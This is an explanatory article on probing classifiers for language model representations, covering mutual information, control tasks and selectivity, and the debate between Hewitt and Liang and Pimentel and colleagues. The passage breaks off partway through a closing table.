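# What Probing Classifiers Can Reveal About Information in Contextual Representations

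## What probes, contextual representations and mutual information are

Probing is a way to study what the internal states of a neural network contain. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict words, turns every sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) before it produces any output. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on those vectors to predict a known property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well on new text, the vectors must contain information about that property. The first such studies date from about 2015 (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021), and the method spread largely because people can't identify such properties by looking at several hundred numbers.

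### From a sentence to vectors

Most of the models studied with probes are transformers. BERT, a transformer from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is often probed. It splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a common word is usually one piece and a rare word several. Each piece gets a starting vector, called the layer-0 vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the input, and one for which of two input texts it belongs to. When the input is a single sentence, the third vector is the same for every piece, so the layer-0 vector depends only on the piece and its position.

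The layers then update these vectors one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors of the whole sentence after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Attention moves information between words. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it can reach, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After one layer, then, the vector for a word already carries contributions from its neighbours, and from there on it is a contextual representation: a vector that changes when the sentence changes. The smaller version of BERT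 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it yields thirteen vectors per word piece, counting layer 0. The larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

What a probe can find depends on which vector it reads. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but its layer-0 vector is the same in both because it is the same word in the same position. From layer 1 onwards, BERT's vectors for "love" can differ, since BERT's attention covers words on both sides. GPT, OpenAI's transformer from the same year, attends only to the left, and "love" has nothing to its left in either sentence. GPT's vector for "love" is therefore identical in the two sentences at every layer, and no probe that reads that vector alone could distinguish the noun from the verb.

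### Two tasks

Researchers debating probing have mostly used two grammatical tasks. One is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word with its word class. The tag set varies with the corpus. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-made grammatical analyses, has 45 tags, while the multilingual scheme described in *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) has a fixed list of 17.

Dependency labelling concerns relations between words. In a dependency analysis, every word except one depends on another word, its head, and each link has a label such as "subject" or "object". Universal Dependencies defines 37 such relations. The probe receives a word and its head and predicts the label. (Finding the head is a harder task, called dependency edge prediction.) Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, illustrate both tasks with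 the first two sentences below; the third adds a verb.

| Sentence | Part of speech of "love" | Head of "love" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| love is blind | noun | blind | subject |
| greed can blind love | noun | blind | object |
| love your neighbour | verb | none | root of the sentence |

Neither task can be solved from the word alone. Tagging has to distinguish the first sentence from the third, and dependency labelling has to distinguish the first from the second. For dependency labelling, even knowing both words is not enough. Universal Dependencies treats "blind" as the head in both sentences, so a classifier given only the identities of "love" and "blind" would receive the same input for both. The sentences differ in the order of these words and in what surrounds them.

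In linguistics, a type is an entry in the vocabulary and a token is one occurrence of it in a text, so these three sentences contain three tokens of the type "love". Layer 0 encodes each token's type and position, and the later layers have to add the context.

### Training a probe

The procedure starts with a corpus in which people have labelled every word. The researcher runs each sentence through the model without changing its parameters and stores the vectors from one chosen layer. When the model splits a word into several pieces, Pimentel and colleagues average the pieces' vectors. For dependency labelling, they join the word's vector and its head's vector end to end. Each vector and its label make one training example.

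The simplest probe is linear. In Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it has the form

$$q(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ and the offsets $b$ give every tag a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With vectors of 768 numbers and 45 tags, $A$ has 34,560 entries, compared with 110 million parameters in the smaller BERT. A more flexible probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, adds a hidden layer, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. This lets it draw boundaries between tags that a linear probe can't. With a thousand hidden units, which is Hewitt and Liang's default, it would have about 813,000 weights for the same task.

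Training changes only the probe's weights, adjusting them until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The probe is then tested on sentences that were not used in training, because a large enough probe could store the label of every training vector and score perfectly on those vectors. Researchers usually keep a third set of text, the validation text, for choosing between probes. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues train 50 probes of varying depth and width, keep the one that does best on the validation text, and report its result on the test text.

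The result may be an accuracy, the share of words whose most probable tag is the right one, or a cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the probe gave the right tag. Cross-entropy connects probing to information theory.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let $T$ be the tag of a word token picked at random from a language, and $R$ the vector that the model computes for it. The entropy of $T$ measures how uncertain the tag is before anyone looks at the vector:

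$$H(T) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

The unit is the bit, and each halving of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, is worth one bit. Suppose a toy language has four tags: half of its tokens are nouns, a quarter verbs, an eighth adjectives and an eighth adverbs. (The probabilities are those that Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, use for coloured marbles.) A noun carries 1 bit, a verb 2, an adjective or adverb 3, and the average is

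$$\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

Four equally common tags would give 2 bits, the most that four tags can give.

Conditional entropy, $H(T\mid R)$, is the average uncertainty about the tag that remains once the vector is known. If the vectors in the toy language reveal only whether a token is a noun, no uncertainty remains for nouns. For the other half of the tokens, the tag is still uncertain, with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, which gives 1.5 bits. So $H(T\mid R)$ is half of 1.5, or 0.75 bits.

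Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

Here the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit, as it should be for vectors that reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Mutual information is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of the tag. It registers any statistical dependence, including the nonlinear ones that a correlation coefficient can miss.

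All of these quantities depend on the true probabilities $p$, which are unknown. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$. Its cross-entropy is the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{q(t\mid r)}$ over tokens and their correct tags, which is the average penalty for predicting with $q$ when the tags follow $p$. Suppose a probe in the toy language recognises every noun but, for every other token, assigns a probability of one third each to verb, adjective and adverb. Its average penalty on the non-nouns is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 1.5 bits under the true probabilities. Averaged over all tokens, its cross-entropy is about 0.79 bits, compared with a conditional entropy of 0.75 bits.

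### Processing cannot add information

The data-processing inequality concerns what happens when a function $f$ turns some variable $X$ into something else:

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X).$$

Anyone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$, so $f(X)$ cannot reduce uncertainty about $T$ more than $X$ does. If $f$ discards information, $f(X)$ may reduce that uncertainty less. For example, stripping the endings from English words would merge "quick" with "quickly" and lose some of the information that separates adjectives from adverbs.

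If $f$ is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output, then nothing is lost. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* takes one line. An injective function has an inverse $f^{-1}$ on its outputs, and the inverse is itself a function, so the inequality applies a second time:

$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;f(X)) \ge I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(X))\big) = I(T;X).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. For example, replacing each letter of a text with the next letter of the alphabet is an injective function, so the resulting text has exactly as much mutual information with the part-of-speech tags as the original, although a reader would find it much harder to assign them.

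A language model is also a function of its input, so Pimentel and colleagues apply the same argument to BERT and conclude that its vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The inequality applies to the complete set of vectors for a sentence, so no layer's complete set can hold more information about the tags than layer 0's. But a single vector, such as the one for "love", can gain information about its own tag in later layers, because attention brings in information from other positions.

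### How a probe's error bounds the information

A probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T\mid R)$, can be measured, and the conditional entropy cannot. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$H_q(T\mid R) - H(T\mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t\mid r)}{q(t\mid r)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big)\Big].$$

The first expectation runs over tokens with their true tags, the second over vectors. The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

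$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H_q(T\mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r[\mathrm{KL}] \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

The entropy of the tags minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the shortfall equals the probe's error. In the toy language, the bound is 1.75 − 0.79 = 0.96 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. The 0.04-bit difference arises because the probe treats verbs, adjectives and adverbs as equally common.

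Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT's vectors for about 204,000 English tokens and tested them on about 25,000. The part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or about 94 per cent of the tags' entropy.

The bound is strictly true of averages over the whole language, which a test set only estimates. An estimate from 25,000 tokens should be fairly steady, but the same study's Marathi test set has only 412, so chance could push the estimate above or below the true value. Low cross-entropy shows that the information is present, but high cross-entropy doesn't show that it is missing, because the probe may have been too weak or had too few examples to find it. Researchers have nonetheless often read poor probe performance as a sign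 of absence, as Belinkov documents with quotations from early probing papers.

Belinkov finds that authors interpret high probe scores even more loosely, as evidence of a representation's "quality" or "readability", or even of how the model does its own job, often without defining these terms. But the score depends on the probe and its labelled examples as well as on the model, and the model never saw those labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task" from its training data, and they devised control tasks with random labels to find out. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction, arguing that the two are the same in terms of mutual information. Belinkov raises a separate concern, that a probe may recover information the model never uses to make its predictions.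 All of them can accept the same 3.38 bits, but they disagree about what a probe's success shows about the model.

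## The case for simple probes checked against control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, and a powerful probe can learn so much from them that its score reveals little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this with photography. A neural network can learn to classify a camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera had learned to classify them.

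The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a model's vectors separate nouns from all other words but do not distinguish verbs from adjectives. If the vectors also reveal which word each represents, a strong probe can memorise from its training labels that "eat" is a verb and "green" an adjective. It will then separate the two classes in new sentences, and a researcher might wrongly credit the model with the distinction. On this view, a high score is evidence about the model only if the probe is too weak to memorise words in this way, or if the researcher has measured how much it can memorise.

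### Linear probes

The usual weak probe is linear. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks and trained these probes separately so that they could not influence the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first of 16 blocks of layers to 31 per cent after the last, with a drop at almost every block.

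By the data-processing inequality, later blocks can't hold more information about the photograph's category than earlier ones, so the falling error must reflect something else. Alain and Bengio's answer is that the network rearranges the information until a linear classifier can use it, which is what it needs to do, because its own last layer is a linear classifier. (The argument is looser for grammar in a language model. The last layer there predicts words, and nothing in the training requires word classes to be linearly readable.)

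Linear probes also have the practical advantage that their training problem is convex. Training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so a low score is unlikely to come from an unlucky training run.

But a weak probe can still do well on a model that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network, with random weights, that was designed to recognise handwritten digits. A linear probe on the raw images misclassified about 8 per cent of digits, and a probe on the random layers misclassified about 2 per cent.

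### Untrained encoders as a baseline

That result suggests training the same probe on a version of the model with random weights to see how much worse it does. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector at each word. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted Penn Treebank tags. The table gives its accuracy on the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences and on the best layer of an untrained LSTM. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning every word its most frequent tag.

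| Labelled data for the probe | Trained model | Untrained model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

When probes were trained on all the data, they tagged words only about three percentage points more accurately from the trained language model than from the untrained one. With 1 per cent of the data, the gap was about twenty points, and the untrained model fell below the word-by-word guess. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which a random network preserves well enough. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. The probes did better with untrained LSTMs than with any trained one, so the trained models' advantage on tags can't come from preserving the neighbours'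 identities.

Random baselines still reveal misleading probe results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test that uses many random networks instead of one. In one experiment, the baseline was 100 copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in all later layers. Linear probes on the last layer of these copies still accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places.

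A random encoder shows how well a given probe can score without the model's training, but it doesn't directly show how much the probe can do by itself. If a probe scores 97 per cent on both the trained and the untrained model, the training may have added nothing, or the probe may have been strong enough to hide what the training added.

### How control tasks work

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to keep the vectors and change the labels. For tagging, they draw one tag at random for each word type and give it to every token of that type. If they draw "adverb" for "love", every "love" in the corpus counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence. They draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control task has about the same mix of labels as the real one. No model could have learned these labels in advance, but a probe can learn them by recognising the word from its vector and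 memorising its label.

Dependency edges need a different control task because the probe must pick a word's head from the words in the sentence, and the number of possible answers varies with the sentence's length. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules, under which it attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. If "love" is assigned the first-word rule, it attaches to "greed" in "greed can blind love" and to itself in "love is blind".

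Memorising can't help with words that never occur in the training text. The best possible score on the tagging control is therefore the share of test tokens whose types the probe has already met, plus lucky guesses on the others. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A selective probe does well on real tags and badly on random ones.

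### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a language model from just before BERT. It has two recurrent layers, each combining an LSTM that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. They trained probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank and measured accuracy on its development set. For dependency edges, the counterpart of the linear probe is a bilinear probe. It scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ by computing $h_j^\top A h_i$ and picks the word with the highest score.

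The table shows results for ELMo's first layer. Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units, here 40 per cent, to zero during training. Weight decay penalises large weights. A linear probe of rank 10 reduces each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags.

| Task | Probe | Setting | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
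| Tags | linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Tags | linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | default, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edges | bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | bilinear | dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edges | bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
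| Edges | one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | one hidden layer | dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Edges | one hidden layer | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on tagging and by 21.6 points on random labels. Judged by tagging accuracy alone, the two probes would seem equivalent. The linear probe can also learn random labels, getting 71.2 per cent of them right.

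Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not make hidden-layer probes selective. It lowered their selectivity on tags and barely changed it on edges, though it helped the linear and bilinear probes. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but their results table lists that figure for the probe with dropout.) Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, and lowered tagging accuracy by just 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tags, but it greatly reduced accuracy on edges.

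The case for simple probes is weaker when the task is to predict the edges of syntactic trees. The most accurate default probe on this task had two hidden layers and reached 93.9 per cent, well above any bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, and they accept that a researcher may need a hidden layer to find it.

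Selectivity also changes how ELMo's layers compare. Earlier studies found that probes tag better from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe does too, with 97.2 per cent accuracy on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy would reflect better access to word identity and would not be evidence about grammar. According to the blog post, the result only reopens the question.

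The same reasoning applies to Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline, which kept ELMo's word vectors and ran a random LSTM over them. A probe with one hidden layer tagged slightly better from this baseline than from ELMo's second layer, 97.1 per cent against 97.0, so judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seems to add nothing to the word vectors. But selectivity was 1.6 on the baseline and 8.8 on the second layer. The probe could recover far less about word identity from the second layer and still tagged almost as well, so it must have used something else in that layer that predicts tags. The evidence from dependency edges is less consistent. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer is more selective for every probe, but their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

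### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines, but they object to this one. Their first complaint is that the control task is trivial. A lookup table solves it with no learned parameters: return the label that the word had in the training text, and for a new word return the most common label. If a share $u$ of the test tokens are new words and the most common label covers a share $m$ of the labels, its accuracy is

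$$1 - u(1-m).$$

If 3 per cent of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15 per cent of words, a probe can score about 97.5 per cent on the control task by memorising the label of each word it has seen and guessing the most common label for the rest. Real tagging also depends on context.

Hewitt and Liang would not dispute the arithmetic, since they describe nearly the same ceiling themselves. They want a task that a probe can solve only by memorising, and the probe gets a vector, so it must first work out which word the vector represents. The objection is a bigger problem for selectivity, which subtracts the score on a task that needs only the word from the score on a task that also needs context. It's not obvious what the difference measures.

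Their second objection is that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Anyone who learns English has to memorise that "green" is an adjective. In Zhang and Bowman's baseline, memorising each word's most frequent tag is enough to get 89.9 per cent of the Penn Treebank's tags right.

A later study strengthens this objection. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for two properties of each word: its inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. Linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer on both properties, much as they were on ELMo. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection (on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy) but near zero for lexemes, even though linear probes on the early layers of English models identified lexemes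 with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high accuracy comes from surface correlations. But the form "walked" practically determines the lexeme "walk", just as it determines its random label in the control task. A probe that recognises word forms will solve both tasks, so selectivity would be low however well a model represented lexemes.

Pimentel and colleagues' third objection is that selectivity favours worse probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, for which the most accurate probe is always the best. One of their examples comes from Hewitt and Liang, who found that the less selective of two probes often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe was combining evidence that a word is plural with evidence that it is a name, which the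 model itself may not do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the same probe makes fewer errors overall and is therefore less likely to mislead. The two probes' accuracies, 97.3 and 97.2 per cent, are so close that the example gives little support to either side.

Simplicity alone is not enough either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) limited the complexity of linear probes and found that the simplest ones did better at tagging with one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1 marking the word type, than with BERT. Simple probes can use little more than a word's identity, which a one-hot vector supplies directly. A control task would have exposed the problem, because a linear probe on one-hot vectors is a lookup table and would do even better on the random labels than on the real ones. The stronger version of the position is therefore that probes should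 be both simple and checked against control tasks.

However, control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang intended as a measure of the probe, also depends on the representation. Their linear probe gets 75.7 per cent of the random labels right on the untrained baseline and 65.2 per cent on ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), by contrast, control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. A difference in selectivity between two models may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words in each.

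### Zhu and Rudzicz's reconciliation

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute with the decomposition that Pimentel and colleagues had used, rearranged to put the probe's cross-entropy on the left:

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_T$, the expected KL divergence, is the probe's error. The entropy of the tags is fixed, so cross-entropy can be low because the vectors are informative (a large $I(T;R)$) or because the probe has learned the task well (a small $\mathrm{KL}_T$). Suppose four tags are equally common, so $H(T)$ is 2 bits, and a probe's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits. The vectors may hold 1.5 bits of information about the tags and the probe may have no error, or the vectors may hold all 2 bits and the probe may have an error of 0.5 bits. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt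 and Liang's distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task is valid after all.

This distinction is milder than the one Hewitt and Liang had in mind, though. A probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information, so even a very good probe can't make the vectors look more informative than they are. But it can make comparisons between models misleading, because a probe may have a smaller error on one model and so do better there, even when the two hold equal information.

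Zhu and Rudzicz then apply the decomposition to the control task. If $C$ is the random label, the difference between the two cross-entropies is

$$H_q(C\mid R) - H_q(T\mid R) = \big[H(C) - H(T)\big] - I(C;R) + I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the vectors, which makes $I(C;R)$ zero. The first bracket doesn't depend on the probe, so the difference equals the mutual information plus a constant, with an error of $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$. Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the real labels and degrade the vectors, for instance by replacing each with one that identifies only the word type. The error in their method is also a difference between two KL terms. Zhu and Rudzicz infer that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

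Hewitt and Liang's labels do not meet that assumption. They are random across word types but fixed for each type, and the vectors reveal the type. If $C$ were independent of the vectors, no probe could get 71.2 per cent of the labels right. When the vector determines the word type, it determines $C$ as well, so $H(C\mid R)$ is zero and the difference reduces to

$$H_q(C\mid R) - H_q(T\mid R) = \mathrm{KL}_C - H_q(T\mid R).$$

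Selectivity measured in bits is the probe's cross-entropy on the control task minus its cross-entropy on the real task. A probe that mastered the control task would score zero or less on any representation, however much grammatical information the representation held. Probes can therefore score higher by failing to memorise, as Pimentel and colleagues had complained, and the score doesn't estimate mutual information.

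The experiments offer limited support for the equivalence of the two criteria. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' measure was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov cites the work as showing that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, which is more than these figures support. Probes with a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear probes, the simplest kind, on both criteria.

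### Controls for other shortcuts

Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues still present them as a baseline for probe accuracy. In their original form, control tasks address one shortcut, in which the probe memorizes a label for each word type. A researcher can sometimes prevent this more directly by testing the probe only on words absent from its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, does this and argues that control tasks then have no purpose.

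Computing selectivity anyway can give a value higher than the probe's score on the real task. This happens in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), where some probes predict statistics of short word sequences and no sequence occurs in both the training and the test data. The control probes do worse than a constant guess, so their scores are negative, and subtracting them adds to the real score.

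Other properties have shortcuts unrelated to word types. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states, taken at successive points in its written reasoning, lead to success. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any link to the particular question. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

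## The case that a representation holds exactly the information in its sentence

Random baselines, control tasks and small probes are all meant to separate what the model contributes to a probe's score from what the probe learned by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this separation makes no sense if the goal is to measure how much information about grammar a representation holds. Given one assumption, they can show without training a probe that the representation holds exactly as much of this information as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned.

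### Probing as measurement

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much a representation "encodes" about a property. Pimentel and colleagues propose that this amount is the mutual information between the tag and the representation, $I(T;R)$. To define it, they assume a true distribution $p(t, s, i)$ over tags, sentences and positions, and treat a labelled corpus as a sample from it. A sentence $s$ and a position $i$ determine the vector, $r = \mathrm{BERT}(s)_i$, so the model adds no randomness.

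As defined, $I(T;R)$ depends only on the language and the model, not on a probe. Researchers need a probe only because nobody knows $p$, and they use it to measure a lower bound on $I(T;R)$, namely $H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$.

The best-performing probe is therefore preferable. On English, their best probe showed that the vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would have shown only that the vectors hold at least 3.01 bits. Both statements would be true, but the weaker probe's figure would be further from the real amount, however simple the probe was.

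On this view, a strong probe's ability to memorise is no reason to reject it. A probe that has memorised that "eat" is a verb must still recognise "eat" from its vector, and if it can, the vector holds information about the word's tag.

Pimentel and colleagues sum this up as "Bigger Probes are Better", which is looser than their argument. They compare probes by cross-entropy on new text, where a large probe that overfits will do worse than a small one, so they use validation text to choose among their 50 probes.

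Work on image networks partly supports both sides. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In simple cases where they could compute the information directly, reconstruction quality tracked it closely when the decoder was optimal (a rank correlation of 0.97) and less closely when they restricted the decoder. But when they compared how much of its input a trained layer and a random layer preserved, a linear decoder and their largest decoder gave the same result in 18 of 20 cases. A weak probe may therefore underestimate the amount of information and still get most comparisons right.

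### The "false dichotomy"

Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. In their terms, learning the task means bringing the probe's probabilities $q(t\mid r)$ close to the true ones, $p(t\mid r)$. But $p(t\mid r)$ is the relation between vectors and tags. A probe that has learned the task perfectly has therefore found exactly the structure that the representation holds, and "encodes linguistic structure" can mean nothing more than holding that structure.

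A footnote limits the charge to an exclusive "or", where only one of the two can be true. Zhu and Rudzicz, who defended the dichotomy, explicitly used an inclusive "or", where a low cross-entropy can have both causes. So the two papers contradict each other less than they appear to.

Hewitt and Liang had also noticed that if a representation is lossless, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The whole argument depends on this fact, which Hewitt and Liang took as a reason to restrict the probe. Pimentel and colleagues turned it into a theorem and doubted that the amount of information was worth asking about.

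### The assumption and the proof

The theorem rests on the assumption that every contextual vector is unique:

$$(s,i) \neq (s',j) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{BERT}(s)_i \neq \mathrm{BERT}(s')_j.$$

Pimentel and colleagues assume that two tokens never share a vector unless they occupy the same position in the same sentence, and they call this assumption mild. All possible sentences could be listed, since each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, but there are too many real-valued vectors to list. Even if the vectors were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the probability that any two were identical would be zero.

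This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because BERT computes its vectors rather than drawing them at random. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues say they ignore. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of the assumption for transformers that read from left to right.

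Given the assumption, BERT is injective, and the one-line proof for injective functions applies to it:

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) \;=\; I(T;S).$$

The inverse $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, which turns the vectors back into the sentence, exists because no two sentences get the same vectors. Therefore $I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.

The proof holds for any property $T$ of the sentence, such as its sentiment or the number of letters in it, and for any model that gives different inputs different vectors, even one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues therefore imply that comparisons between trained and untrained networks, such as Zhang and Bowman's, don't measure a difference in the amount of information, provided that both networks meet this condition. If they do, then when Zhang and Bowman trained probes on 1 per cent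 of the labels, the trained network's lead of twenty points must have come from something other than extra information.

### What a perfect probe would measure

The assumption is stronger than the theorem requires. The theorem needs only the complete set of vectors to identify the sentence, while the assumption has every single vector identify both its sentence and its position. A perfect probe that read just one BERT vector would therefore measure $I(T;S)$, the information in the whole sentence. (The tag belongs to one word, so "the sentence" here includes the position of that word.)

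A researcher might hope to learn more by subtracting a baseline, such as the information in the word type, $W$. With perfect probes the difference is

$$I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S\mid W),$$

which is how much the rest of the sentence adds to knowing the word. Pimentel and colleagues call such a difference the gain. It is a fact about English or Finnish, and BERT does not appear in it. ELMo would give the same number, as would any other model with unique vectors. They conclude that "a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the actual representations", and that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is, on their own definition of probing, nonsensical.

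Classifiers learn faster from BERT's vectors than from raw text, even though, on this argument, both hold the same information. This is possible because mutual information measures how much someone who already knew the true probabilities could infer, so it doesn't reflect how hard those probabilities are to learn. For example, a Finnish sentence holds the same information about its grammar whether or not the reader knows Finnish.

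Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original authors, later made this limit explicit in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They write that the earlier argument needs a probe that matches the true distribution, while real probes learn from finite data. They add that someone with unlimited data and computation would have no reason to use a pretrained model. So the theorem is correct, but no probing experiment meets its assumptions.

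### How much one vector can hold

Taken literally, the claim that a representation holds exactly the information in its sentence is true of the complete set of vectors. Whether it is true of a single vector depends on which words can influence that vector.

| What the probe reads | What it depends on | The most it can hold about the word's tag |
|---|---|---|
| The word's layer-0 vector | the word and its position | what the word and its position reveal |
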